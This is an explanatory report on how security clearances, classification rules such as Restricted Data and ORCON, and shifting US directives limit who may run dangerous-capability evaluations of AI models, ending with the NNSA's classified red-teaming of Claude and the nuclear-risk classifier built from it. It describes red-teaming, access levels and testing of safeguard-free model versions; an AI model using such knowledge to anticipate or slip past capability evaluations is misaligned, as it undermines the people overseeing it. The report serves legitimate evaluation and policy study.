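# Security Clearances and Classified Information as Limits on Who Can Test AI Models

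## How secrecy enters the testing of AI models

Companies that build advanced AI models, and some governments, test the models to learn whether they could help someone cause mass harm. Some of these tests cover nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or breaking into protected computer networks, and some of the knowledge used to write them or mark the answers is classified. Governments share classified information only with people they have vetted. In the United States and Britain, people who pass vetting receive a security clearance, which is a government's decision that it may trust them with classified information up to a stated level. Even a researcher who is very good at testing AI models cannot see this information without a clearance.

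Dangerous-capability evaluations, as these tests are usually called, check whether an AI model can do, or help a person do, something that could cause mass harm. One method is red-teaming, in which experts try to get harmful output from a model.

### The five parts of an evaluation

An evaluation starts from a threat model, which is an account of who would do what harm, and by what steps. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government's AI testing body, describes in detail how testers work from a threat model. If the concern is a beginner with no training, the institute's testers want prompts that read like a beginner's, and they may take them from recorded conversations between such people and AI systems.

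Testers derive the tasks from the threat model. A task can be a short question, a long job with many steps, or a puzzle called a "capture the flag", where the model has to find text that the testers have hidden in a target computer system. When the real task is too dangerous to set, testers use a harmless stand-in and have to show, with the help of specialists, that success on it is evidence of how the model would do on the real task.

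Testers then have to mark the answers. A capture-the-flag puzzle is easy to mark because the model either produces the hidden text or doesn't. An open question about chemistry is harder. At UK AISI, a specialist writes a rubric listing what a good answer must contain, and a second AI model uses it to mark each reply. The institute calibrates these marks against scores from human experts.

The fourth part is access to the model. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides it into three levels. With black-box access, evaluators can only send questions and read the output. With grey-box access, they can also see some of the model's internal workings. With white-box access, they can see everything and retrain the model on new data. UK AISI also wants a version that the developer has not trained to refuse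 harmful requests, because a refusal can hide what the model can do.

Finally, the testers write up the result, comparing the model's scores with those of other models or of people working without AI, and relating them to the threat model.

Any one of the five can be secret while the other four are open. For example, a bakery owner who sells a ginger biscuit made from an unpublished recipe might wonder whether a chatbot could help a rival copy it.

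A tester may have heard in confidence that a particular rival has just bought a certain kind of oven. She asks the same chatbot everyone else uses ordinary questions about that oven, marks the replies against the manufacturer's manual, and publishes the score. The only secret is her reason for asking about ovens, which is the threat model in this example.

A test question can itself reveal a secret. Many cookery books explain how to stop candied yuzu from burning in a biscuit, but a rival who saw a tester ask that question would learn that the recipe contains yuzu. In other cases, the answer key is secret. Any customer could ask a chatbot "What is in this biscuit?", but marking the reply requires the recipe.

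Access to a model can also be secret. A software company might let the owner try an unannounced chatbot on condition that she tells nobody about it, even if every question and answer she uses comes from a library book. Finally, a test whose questions, answers and chatbot are all public can still produce a score worth hiding. If only one chatbot out of ten can guide a beginner all the way to a passable copy, the rival could learn from the published result which one to use.

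In a real evaluation, the parts that are classified determine which steps an uncleared tester cannot do. If only the answer key is classified, the tester can put the questions to the model but needs someone with a clearance to grade the responses. Automated grading does not remove this restriction, because the rubric contains the same classified facts and the grading model would have to run on a computer approved for classified information.

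When test questions are secret, just entering them into a model that runs on its developer's computers discloses them to the developer. UK AISI deals with a mild form of this problem when it seeks guarantees that developers will not log its tests.

The institute also reports that detailed threat modelling often requires highly sensitive information about paths to harm and the people who might take them. It wrote that it was still working out how to tell a developer about a finding that might involve national security.

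### Levels, clearances and sponsors

The eCFR's *§ 117.3 Acronyms and Definitions*, part of the federal rule for contractors who handle classified information, defines the three US levels of classification. Information is Confidential if its unauthorised disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security, Secret if the damage would be serious, and Top Secret if it would be exceptionally grave. The official who classifies it must be able to identify or describe the damage. Britain also has three levels, OFFICIAL, SECRET and TOP SECRET, according to *National security vetting UK*, a guide from the recruitment site Security Cleared Jobs.

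Only officials with written authority may make the initial decision to classify American information. Anyone who later paraphrases or restates part of a classified document must give the new text the same marking. A test question or rubric that restates a line of a Secret report is therefore also Secret.

Under Executive Order 13526 (reproduced on govinfo), the presidential order behind the three levels, information does not automatically lose its classification when someone discloses the same facts without permission. A fact can therefore be on the open internet, where an AI model may have picked it up in training, and still be classified. Information on nuclear weapons design has its own legal category, Restricted Data, under a separate statute.

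Under the contractor rule, a person may read classified information only if they have a clearance, have signed a non-disclosure agreement and have a need-to-know. Need-to-know means that someone who already holds the information has determined that the person requires it for a particular classified task. A specialist in testing AI models, even with the highest clearance, may therefore not read a weapons physicist's classified files unless the job calls for them.

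To see how these rules fit together, suppose an outside group, an American non-profit with five staff, wants to write one test question based on a Secret report.

The testing group itself needs a facility clearance, which is a government's decision that a company or other organisation may have access to classified information. Under the eCFR's *§ 117.9 Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information*, the group cannot apply for a clearance itself and must be sponsored by a government agency or an already cleared contractor. There must also be a legitimate government need for the group to see the material, and the group's own view that the test would be useful does not meet that requirement.

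Once a group has a sponsor, officials assess the group itself. It must be organized under US law, be located in the United States, and have no foreign ownership or influence that the government judges to be against the national interest. Its senior manager, its security officer and the official who watches for insider threats all need clearances, and the last two must be US citizens. In a group of five, that could be most of the staff. An agency may instead request a limited facility clearance for a single, narrowly defined contract, but it must then explain the compelling need and formally accept the risk.

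The people who will write the question also need clearances and, like the group, cannot apply for their own. According to *Can a Company Sponsor a Security Clearance?*, an explainer from the job site ClearedJobs.Net, the employing contractor starts the process for its staff and the government decides whether to grant the clearance. Each writer must then have a need-to-know for the report.

A facility clearance does not include permission to store classified material, which requires separate approval. A newly cleared group may therefore have to work with such material on government premises or at another contractor's site.

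Sensitive compartmented information is classified intelligence that concerns or derives from intelligence sources, methods or analysis. People may store, process or discuss it only in a sensitive compartmented information facility, or SCIF. According to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's glossary entry *Sensitive Compartmented Information Facility (SCIF)*, a SCIF can be anything from a single area to a whole building, provided that it is accredited under the standards of the Director of National Intelligence. Work at Secret level does not automatically require a SCIF. If a test does require one, either the model has to run on approved equipment or someone has to turn the classified information into a question that can safely be used outside the SCIF.

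Security clearance in Britain also depends on sponsorship. The government's guidance for applicants, *United Kingdom Security Vetting*, requires a sponsor to confirm that a role needs a clearance before the application can begin. The sponsoring authority, not the individual, owns the clearance and must notify the vetting service when the holder leaves. Britain has five main levels of personal clearance. The highest is Developed Vetting, which includes an interview that usually lasts about three hours and covers family, money, travel and general political views.

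In both countries, an evaluator gets access to secrets only at somebody else's request and keeps it only while the need lasts. This arrangement is ordinary for a firm that makes missile parts, but it is more awkward for an outside evaluator (a person or body that tests a model and belongs neither to its developer nor to a government), because the evaluator's value lies partly in choosing what to test.

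### Information that is sensitive but not classified

Much of what evaluators keep confidential has never been reviewed for classification. A developer's training methods and unreleased models are trade secrets. Instructions for removing a model's safeguards are dangerous to publish, but that alone does not make them classified.

American rules have a middle category, controlled unclassified information. It covers material that the government creates or possesses, or that others hold on its behalf, and that a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires or permits agencies to protect. The eCFR definition excludes classified information and anything a private body keeps in its own systems that neither came from the government nor was made for it. An AI company's own trade secrets would normally be neither classified nor controlled unclassified information.

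Contracts protect the information instead. Charnock and colleagues list non-disclosure agreements, temporary accounts that expire automatically, limits on what each evaluator can see, and reading rooms on the company's premises. UK AISI handles two kinds of sensitive material, the commercial secrets of the companies whose models it tests and its own knowledge of how people could misuse those models. It divides its staff into groups with lists of named members and assigns code names to each main AI company and each pre-release testing exercise. The institute says these groups operate on a "need-to-know" basis, so the phrase in a testing document does not prove that anything in it is a state secret.

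Biology has a lot of material that is sensitive but not classified. The steps of a laboratory method may be spread over a dozen published papers, none of them classified. If an evaluator gathers those steps into a set of questions with reference answers, most people in the field would rather not post the set online. Whoever made the set decides who may see it, and a signed agreement is enough to give someone access.

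In practice, company secrets and classified information differ in who can grant access to them. A developer can show its unreleased model to any evaluator who signs its terms, but it cannot show anyone the government's secrets. A Top Secret clearance, in turn, gives nobody a right to a company's model. A test that uses classified questions on an unreleased model therefore needs permission from both the developer and the government, which have different worries.

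### Who does the testing

AI developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google evaluate their own models and decide which outsiders can test them before release. Outside evaluators include METR and Apollo Research, which specialise in testing advanced models.

The US government's contact point for developers is a small centre inside NIST that has changed its name twice. It began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025, according to NIST, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, the name on its published assessments of models such as the Chinese GLM-5.2. In late September 2026 an executive order told agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence", according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new 'Super Intelligence Force'*. NIST now calls the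 centre the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

The US centre's remit includes leading unclassified evaluations of AI capabilities that may threaten national security, and developers take part voluntarily. The centre has $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and no permanent leader, according to the Associated Press (*Staff at the US center for AI safety*, ABC News, 2026). It brings in experts from other agencies, more than ten of them by May 2026, through a group called the TRAINS Taskforce.

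Two agencies in that group hold much of the secret knowledge. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the Energy Department, is responsible for nuclear weapons. The National Security Agency (NSA) handles signals intelligence and cybersecurity. An executive order of June 2026 gave the NSA's director a role in building a classified process for measuring what AI models can do in cyber operations.

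The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, can draw on government expertise in national security because it is a state body. It gives this as one reason for having state evaluators.

### Three questions, and the evidence for them

Three kinds of evidence help show which tests only cleared people, or only a government, can run. Statutes, regulations and executive orders show what the law reserves for them. Reports of tests that governments have run with secret material show which of the five parts were secret in practice and who handled them. Experiments without secret material show how far a team gets with public or invented questions, but they cannot show what the team missed unless someone with access to the secrets checks.

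The evidence on how far clearance rules shrink the pool of outside evaluators is mostly statistics on how many people hold clearances and how long the process takes. The totals include cleared people in every occupation, and far fewer people have both a clearance and the skills to test an AI model.

The record of contracted testing is the place to check whether cleared contractors (private organisations with a facility clearance and cleared staff) solve the problem, though it is bound to be patchy. The eCFR rule bars contractors from using their facility clearance for advertising or promotion but lets them advertise jobs that require a personal clearance, so a vacancy notice can be better evidence than a company's website.

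Policy arguments are relevant to all three questions. They are weak evidence of what happens inside classified tests, since many of the people making them have never seen one, but they weigh the drawbacks of secrecy against its benefits and include proposals for dividing a test so that outsiders can do the open parts. Most of the documented cases are American. For comparison, Britain has a state tester that works under different secrecy rules, and the European Union has a code of practice that calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators.

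## What laws and directives say about who may run which test

A person who wants to run a dangerous-capability evaluation with classified material may need a security clearance, permission from the agency that owns the information, or a government job. Meeting one of these requirements does not meet the others. People who discuss AI testing often reduce all three to "you need a clearance", which makes some tests look more closed to outsiders than they are and others more open.

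An engineer at a defence firm who has a Top Secret clearance might have to mark a model's answers about a foreign missile. Her clearance means the government already trusts her with material at that level. If the answer key comes from an intelligence report, however, the agency that wrote the report may have kept the right to decide who else sees it, in which case she also needs its consent. Working for a contractor does not weaken her clearance and seldom affects the consent. Her contractor status does matter if the marking turns up a new fact that somebody thinks should be secret, because only a government official can decide that.

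### Restricted Data

Most American secrets become secret because an official decides that they should. Under Executive Order 13526, the government must also own or control the information, or have produced it or had someone else produce it. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, information that fits a legal definition is secret without such a decision. The definition, which appears in the Department of Energy's *Restricted Data*, covers all information on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (plutonium and enriched uranium) and the use of that material to produce energy. It excludes only information that officials have declassified or removed from the category.

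Information that fits the definition is therefore Restricted Data from the start, whoever produced it. Encyclopedia writers and lawyers call such information "born classified", a reading that the article *Restricted Data* traces to the words "all data" in the Atomic Energy Act. On this reading, a physics student who works out a fact about warhead design without seeing a government document has produced Restricted Data.

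The Energy Department explained in the Federal Register (2018) that the Atomic Energy Act gives it authority over Restricted Data across the whole government. However, under the U.S. Code, it decides jointly with the Defense Department whether to publish data that mainly concern the military use of atomic weapons, and the President settles disagreements. The Code also gives the Director of National Intelligence a role in decisions about information on other countries' atomic programmes.

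The Code of Federal Regulations also requires the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy to determine in writing whether information that people in the United States generated privately, outside a government contract, is Restricted Data. Neither may delegate the decision. It is unclear whether the determination makes the information secret or only records that it already was, which matters to anyone who held or published it beforehand.

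The closest thing to a precedent dates from 1979. Howard Morland, a journalist without a clearance, had pieced together an account of how a hydrogen bomb works from public sources and interviews. The government sued under the Atomic Energy Act to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing it, and a federal judge in Wisconsin granted a preliminary injunction. Months later, a newspaper printed similar material and the government dropped the case. No appeals court ruled on whether the Act can make a private person's own work secret.

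Suppose an uncleared tester asks an AI model how part of a warhead works and gets a long, detailed reply. The reply could be Restricted Data even though no person wrote it, because the statutory definition depends on what the information is about. The regulation on private work refers to "persons in the United States", and it is an open question whether that covers a company's model or the tester who typed the prompt. The tester cannot tell whether the reply contains a secret, since it may be wrong or may repeat something the Energy Department declassified decades ago. A published booklet, *Subject Area Indicators and Key Word List for Restricted Data*, is meant to help people spot unmarked material, but it is not a classification guide. She could use it to learn that the topic is sensitive, but not whether a particular sentence is secret.

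A tester cannot easily ask an expert whether a model's reply about nuclear weapons is correct. The Code of Federal Regulations (2013), an older edition, contained a "no comment policy" under which people with authorised access were not to confirm classified information that had reached the public. A weapons physicist who marks the reply as correct is confirming it. If the tester sends the reply to the Energy Department and the Secretary rules that it is Restricted Data, she has been storing Restricted Data on an unapproved computer. So has the developer, if it logs conversations.

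An outside evaluator without access to Restricted Data is unlikely to commit a crime by getting a reply from an AI model that contains it. The Atomic Energy Act's heaviest penalties are for people who disclose Restricted Data intending to harm the United States or help another country, or with reason to believe that this will happen. Publishing the reply in a paper about the model's dangerous capabilities would be much riskier, because the rest of the paper would explain why the information is dangerous. Outside evaluators without access therefore have a good reason not to ask questions that could produce such replies. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which has run classified tests of AI models for nuclear risks, can ask these questions and mark the replies as classified.

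The same reasoning may apply to the model itself. If a model reliably produces Restricted Data, its weights (the numbers that store what it learned in training) arguably contain some. Officials had this possibility in mind in 2024, when President Biden signed the *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (NSM-25). He told the Energy Department to test models for nuclear risk and then recommend any corrective action needed to "prevent unauthorized disclosure of restricted data" under the Act. He did not say what a developer would have to do with a model that failed.

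The Act does not reserve Restricted Data to government employees. Contractors' staff can see it once the government has investigated them, and the Energy Department has its own clearances for this, called Q and L. Contractors run the three national laboratories that design American nuclear weapons, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia. Under federal regulations (10 CFR Part 1016), private holders of an "access permit" can also have Restricted Data if the government approves their premises. Those permits are for civil uses of atomic energy, so they would be of little help to someone testing weapons knowledge. Another regulation, 10 CFR Part 95, has a provision on access for representatives of the International Atomic Energy Agency. A tester at a private company can therefore use weapons data, but needs a clearance and the Energy Department's permission.

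### Originator control over intelligence

Under Executive Order 13526, an agency that receives a classified document from another agency can usually pass it on without asking, provided the new reader meets the ordinary conditions for access. The agency that wrote the document can prevent this by marking it. Intelligence agencies do so with the marking ORCON, short for "originator controlled". In its full form, the marking covers extracting information as well as sharing it, so a tester who takes one detail from an ORCON report to make a test question needs the consent of the agency that wrote the report.

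Suppose an Energy Department physicist has a CIA report on what a particular group knows about enriching uranium, and she is writing test questions with colleagues from several agencies. If the report is marked ORCON, she needs the CIA's agreement before she can put a detail from it into the questions or brief the Commerce Department's testers on it, even if everyone involved has a Top Secret clearance. The CIA may well hesitate, because each new reader adds to the danger for its source, while other departments get most of the benefit of a better test.

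An ORCON marking does not in itself exclude contractors. Under Director of Central Intelligence Directive 6/6 of 2001, an agency that received an ORCON report could share it with its own contractors if they worked in government facilities. American agencies once used another marking, NOCONTRACT, for reports that no contractor could see, but they retired it in the 1990s.

Intelligence that includes a company's proprietary information can be marked PROPIN. Under Directive 6/6, contractors could see a PROPIN report only if both the originating agency and the company agreed. If an AI developer gave an intelligence agency trade secrets about an unreleased model, and the agency put them in a PROPIN report, a contracted tester would need approval from both the agency and the developer to read it under that rule.

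An evaluator's nationality can matter more than their employer. The NOFORN marking bars release of information to foreign nationals, which would exclude most foreign evaluators, including UK AISI's staff, even if they hold clearances at home.

The rules closest to "government employees only" apply to unclassified information. Agencies can mark controlled unclassified information FED ONLY, which limits it to federal employees, or NOCON, which keeps it from contractors. An agency could give a cleared contractor a Secret set of test questions while withholding an unclassified memo about how it plans to use the results.

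### Decisions that only officials can make

Federal law reserves some work for government employees. The Federal Activities Inventory Reform Act of 1998 defines an inherently governmental function as one "so intimately related to the public interest" that federal employees must perform it. These functions include making value judgements on the government's behalf and using discretion in applying its authority. They do not include gathering information for officials or giving them advice or recommendations.

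The rules seem to let contractors test AI models while officials keep the decisions, and most steps of an evaluation fit this division. A contractor who drafts questions, runs the model and marks the answers is gathering information, and one who recommends that a developer hold a model back is giving advice. An official must decide whether a new fact from the test should be classified, although a contractor who copies from a classified source applies that source's marking without asking anyone. Officials also choose the score above which the government will treat a model as dangerous, and they set such a threshold for cyber capabilities under Executive Order 14409.

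Practice in the nuclear weapons complex supports this reading. Contractors' employees design the warheads, and it would be strange if the law kept them from asking an AI model questions about warheads. The TRAINS Taskforce has included both federal agencies and contractor-run laboratories since the US AI Safety Institute set it up in November 2024. Its first members included ten of the Energy Department's seventeen national laboratories, and at least nine of them were contractor-run, because contractors run all but one of the seventeen.

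Contractor-run tests raise more concern when a score leads straight to a decision. A 2011 policy letter from the White House's procurement office warned agencies against letting a contractor's work come so close to the final product that it pre-empts the official's judgement. If an agency treats any model scoring above 60 per cent on a classified chemistry test as dangerous, the contractor who picks the questions and writes the rubric can push a model over that line by choosing slightly easier questions. An official still signs the result but may have no independent way to check it. Agencies can guard against this by having their own staff review the questions, which requires officials who understand both chemistry and AI testing.

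The rules on inherently governmental functions apply only to work an agency hires someone else to do. An outside evaluator such as METR that tests a model on its own account exercises no government authority, so it can call the model dangerous, though not on behalf of the United States. The rules also do not stop a cleared contractor from running an entire classified test, as long as officials control the threshold and decide what happens next.

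### NSM-25 and its repeal

Those rules determine who may see secret material and who may make decisions. Presidents and cabinet secretaries have decided which agency runs which test, and they have changed the arrangements several times since 2024.

NSM-25, which the Biden White House issued on 24 October 2024, gave the Commerce Department, acting through the AI Safety Institute, the government's lead on "voluntary unclassified pre-deployment safety testing" for cyber, biological and chemical risks and the risk of models acting autonomously. The Energy Department was to lead on nuclear risk, even for unclassified tests.

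The orders to the other agencies differed in strength. The NSA had 120 days to develop rapid classified tests of how far models could speed up offensive cyber operations if misused. The Energy Department, mainly through the NNSA, was only to "seek to develop" rapid tests of nuclear and radiological risk, though the memorandum described them in detail. The department was to have infrastructure for classified and unclassified tests, including tests with Restricted Data. It was also to have an interface for human red-teaming and secure ways of moving companies' models into its facilities. The day after Biden signed, the Department of Energy's *DOE and NNSA Advance Historic Effort to Harness AI National Security Mission* (2024) described the NNSA's role as leading the government's testing of frontier models for nuclear and radiological risk.

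NSM-25 broadly gave unclassified tests to Commerce, nuclear tests to Energy and cyber tests to the NSA. However, Commerce also had unclassified cyber tests, and Energy's nuclear work included unclassified tests.

Plans for classified biological and chemical tests were less advanced. The Departments of Energy and Homeland Security and the AI Safety Institute had 210 days to write a roadmap for them, and the Department of Energy had 270 days to start a pilot project with suitable facilities. The roadmap had to include safeguards so that nobody would mistake the tests for weapons development. The United States has renounced biological weapons by treaty, and if a government laboratory studies how well a model could help make one, other countries might think the laboratory is developing weapons.

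NSM-25 also required the agencies to share test results with the AI Safety Institute within 30 days, subject to secrecy rules, and the institute was to pass worrying findings to the developer. The Energy Department had to send the President an assessment at least once a year. The first deadline for building tests fell in February 2025, a month after President Trump took office and revoked the executive order that had called for the memorandum.

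Trump left NSM-25 itself in place until June 2026, when he rescinded it "and associated guidance" in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The new memorandum is mostly about getting AI into military and intelligence use quickly. In a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*, the White House accused NSM-25 of imposing "ideological mandates" and encouraging dependence on single suppliers, but did not object to how Biden had divided the tests.

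The public text of Trump's NSPM-11 does not assign the nuclear, cyber, biological or chemical tests to anyone. The testing it orders covers AI systems for the government's own use. The Secretary of War (acting through the NSA's director) and the Director of National Intelligence had 120 days to submit standard methods for testing and verifying these systems, at suitable levels of classification. Officials were also to plan an AI test range for national security uses. Agencies may offer willing companies joint red-team exercises and help with vetting staff, and Trump ordered a reserve of outside experts. The memorandum also has a classified annex, due within 90 days of signature, and the public cannot know whether it assigns any new testing.

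Trump's repeal ended duties but left agencies' statutory powers intact, and NSPM-11 expressly preserves those powers. The Energy Department therefore keeps its authority over Restricted Data, and no other agency can write a test from that material without the department's agreement. No published order still requires the department to evaluate a frontier model within 30 days of receiving it or to report to the President every year. The NNSA may continue testing, but a future Energy Secretary could stop the work without violating any published instruction.

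Executive Order 14409, also issued in June 2026, restored the NSA's part in cyber testing. DiMolfetta's (2026) *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* reported that by August the agency had a key role in the government's new voluntary testing programme, though its deputy director did not name the participating companies. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the White House finalised the programme's framework in August but did not publish it. The Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit, sued for the documents and reached an agreement with the government in September, but officials still declined to hand over key papers, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether contractors or independent evaluators have any place in the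 programme.

No known order replaces Biden's assignment of classified biological and chemical tests in NSM-25. Of all the assignments in that memorandum, this one is the least likely to still be in effect, because no statute comparable to the Atomic Energy Act supports it and the June 2026 order is about cyber capabilities.

### CAISI's remit and the May 2026 agreements

The unclassified tests survived the repeal because by then they had a separate basis. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the AI Safety Institute into CAISI and set out its tasks in the *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*. CAISI was to make voluntary agreements with private developers and evaluators and to "lead unclassified evaluations" of capabilities that may endanger national security. His examples were cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. Like Biden, he left out nuclear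 weapons.

The remit in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* is nearly word for word the same, with "SI" in place of "AI". The new term has not widened the remit, because for now it covers the same systems as the existing legal definition of artificial intelligence, according to Mondaq's *The White House Adopts "Super Intelligence" Terminology And Launches SI-Powered America.gov* (2026).

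The centre's remit does not rule out classified work. The "unclassified" limit applies to the national-security evaluations that the centre leads. Lutnick also told it to lead assessments of what American and foreign systems can do, with no such limit, and to work with the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments and the intelligence agencies on evaluations. In the AI Action Plan of July 2025, the administration gave CAISI the lead in evaluating frontier models for national-security risks, together with agencies that have expertise in cyber, chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive risks. The centre can therefore take part in a classified test if another agency supplies the classified information. NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* (December 2025) describes the centre's own capability tests as covering cyber, chemistry and biology.

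CAISI expanded this route on 5 May 2026 through agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST announced in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* that the agreements "support testing in classified environments" and that evaluators from across government may take part. By then, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased, and developers often supplied versions with reduced safeguards or none.

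Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* went further than NIST, stating that the models will be tested in classified environments. NIST's wording allows such tests but does not promise them. NIST described the TRAINS Taskforce as a place where evaluators from different agencies regularly give CAISI feedback, not as the body that would run the tests. Taskforce members would still need permission from the Energy Department to see Restricted Data and from the originating agency to see an ORCON report.

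In the agreements, these three companies have now accepted terms that allow classified testing of their unreleased models. Outside evaluators gain nothing directly, since NIST's announcement did not mention them.

Private bodies already do some of the unclassified work. In October 2026 Scale AI, a company that prepares training data and tests for AI models, released DualChem, a chemistry test it had developed with the centre. Experts curated its 600 questions and doctoral-level reviewers checked them, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. Scale keeps the data private so that models cannot learn the test in advance. A private company could build this test without classified information, and officials can still decide what to do about the scores.

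CAISSI's role is easier to change than the Energy Department's, because Lutnick created it with a statement and a later secretary could rewrite it with another. The June 2026 text of a bill from the House Science Committee (2026) would establish a centre for AI at NIST by statute. In October the administration was planning to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, according to a report by The Information relayed in CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. The Associated Press reports that CAISSI has stopped publishing its research. A White House task force has 120 days to report on subjects that include standards for advanced models, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, so the testing assignments may well change again.

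### Requirements by domain

Outside the nuclear field, Executive Order 13526 governs what may be classified. It lets officials classify information on subjects that include weapons systems, military plans, intelligence sources, weaknesses in important systems and the development of weapons of mass destruction, but only if the information is the government's. If a model works out a dangerous laboratory method from published papers, the method is not classified, even if a government laboratory has a Secret report describing it. An uncleared biologist can grade the model's answer from her own knowledge, but someone who has read the Secret report may not use it to help her.

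American export controls can also restrict tests that involve conventional weapons. A company generally needs a licence before it shows a foreign national technical data on military equipment, even when the data are unclassified. A testing group in California with two Canadian engineers may therefore need a licence for a project that requires no clearances.

Cleared contractors can lawfully run the test in every domain below, unless a marking on a particular document excludes them. The last column gives the public position as of autumn 2026.

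| Domain | What is secret | Whose permission a tester needs | Cleared person or official? | Which agency has the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | Weapons design and production of nuclear material, whoever generates the information, unless officials have released it | Energy Department; also the originating agency for intelligence reports | Cleared person. Only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy can rule on privately generated data | Energy Department keeps control of the data by statute; its order to test lapsed with NSM-25 |
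| Cyber | Government hacking tools and methods, unpublished weaknesses, intelligence on attackers | NSA or whichever agency the information came from | Cleared person for classified tests; anyone for tests from public material. Officials set the threshold | NSA for classified tests, under Executive Order 14409; CAISSI for unclassified ones |
| Biological | Threat intelligence and some government defence research; most laboratory methods are public | The agency that classified the information, often Defense or Homeland Security | Cleared person for the classified part; no clearance for the rest | CAISSI for unclassified tests; no public order for classified ones |
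| Chemical | Threat intelligence and some military research | The agency that classified the information, often Defense or Homeland Security | Cleared person for the classified part; no clearance for the rest | CAISSI for unclassified tests; no public order for classified ones |
| Intelligence | Sources, methods and many finished reports | The originating agency, where it has marked the report ORCON | Cleared person, with special access for the most sensitive material; NOFORN excludes foreigners | No public assignment for testing commercial models; agencies test what they use themselves |
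| Conventional weapons | Performance and weaknesses of weapons systems, military plans | Usually the Defense Department or one of the armed services | Cleared person for classified data; export controls can exclude foreigners from the rest | No public assignment for testing commercial models; agencies test what they use themselves |

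## Reports of classified nuclear tests of AI models

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) began testing Anthropic's AI model Claude for nuclear risk in April 2024, six months before President Biden ordered the Energy Department to develop such tests. The NNSA's work with Claude is the best-documented classified test of a commercial AI model, although the agency has not published its findings and most of what the public knows comes from Anthropic. The company has described in some detail how government specialists helped it build a safeguard without revealing secrets.

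### Claude in a Top Secret cloud

Anthropic disclosed the project in November 2024. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* reported that the NNSA had been red-teaming Claude 3 Sonnet since April to see whether people could misuse it, for example to develop weapons. The pilot was due to run until February 2025 and include the newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a Top Secret environment.

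Anthropic got Claude into that environment through its existing partnership with Amazon Web Services, which runs cloud computing for Top Secret government work. The Energy Department already had several of Amazon's Top Secret servers when the project began, according to WIRED's *Anthropic Has a Plan to Keep Its AI From Building a Nuclear Weapon* (2025).

In a Top Secret cloud, an NNSA specialist can ask Claude a classified question and grade the reply without the question, reply or grade leaving the government's system. Anthropic can supply the model without its staff seeing the question.

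It is unclear how secret the questions could be. Restricted Data, the legal category for nuclear weapons information, has its own access rules, and a computer approved for Top Secret intelligence is not automatically approved for warhead designs. The NNSA did not announce its first cloud environment with agency-wide authorisation to process secret and Restricted Data until 2026, according to FedScoop's *NNSA aims to balance modernization, asset protection amid Genesis Mission*. The 2024 testers may have had a narrower approval, or they may have kept the most sensitive facts out of their prompts and used them only to judge the replies.

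NNSA staff did the red-teaming. Anthropic also credits the Energy Department's national laboratories as partners in the evaluation. Contractors run most of these laboratories. Marina Favaro, who led Anthropic's national security policy, told Axios that developers need the government's expertise to evaluate some national-security risks.

Anthropic wrote in its 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, its published report on the model's testing, that it ran no nuclear tests of its own and that the NNSA gave it only high-level metrics and guidance. Anthropic therefore had to decide whether to release the model knowing roughly how it had done, but not which questions it had answered well.

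Anthropic did not disclose the pilot's findings, though it told Axios it planned to share them with scientific laboratories and other organisations so they could run their own tests. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether Claude ever gave the NNSA's specialists a dangerous answer, or whether Claude 3.5 Sonnet did worse than its predecessor.

### From secret findings to a list of warning signs

After a year of red-teaming, the NNSA drew on the results to give Anthropic a list of indicators that a conversation might be about developing a nuclear weapon rather than about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. According to Anthropic, the NNSA wrote the list at a classification level that let it share the list with the company's team.

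A museum can do something similar with its alarm system. The head of security knows where the sensors are and keeps the wiring plan locked away, but she can still tell a new guard to report any visitor who photographs the ceiling and ignores the paintings. The guard can do this well without seeing the plan, though he may guess that there is something in the ceiling.

The NNSA's list also reveals which subjects worry the government. The Energy Department has accepted this kind of disclosure before, in its published keyword booklet for Restricted Data.

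Anthropic has not stated the list's classification level. However, it used the list to build a tool that it runs on ordinary customer conversations, and it offered to share the approach with competitors, both of which would have been difficult with a classified list. NNSA officials presumably made sure that the indicators contained nothing secret.

Anthropic's staff used the list to build a program, called a classifier, that sorts conversations about nuclear subjects into harmful and benign.

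They then needed to test whether it worked. They could not use real conversations because Anthropic had promised its users privacy. The NNSA's own test questions would have been better still, but the agency had to keep certain information classified. Anthropic instead used example prompts from the NNSA to generate more than 300 others, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk of nuclear weapons*. Some were meant to be worrying and some harmless, so each prompt had an expected label.

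Anthropic ran the prompts through the classifier and sent the results to the NNSA, whose specialists checked that the classifier's scores matched the expected labels. The company adjusted the classifier based on their comments and repeated the process.

A specialist who confirms that a prompt is harmful reveals only that the prompt worries the government. She does not have to explain why, and the reason may be secret. From several hundred such judgements, a classifier learns a good deal about which prompts the government considers harmful, and Anthropic's engineers do not need to learn the physics behind them.

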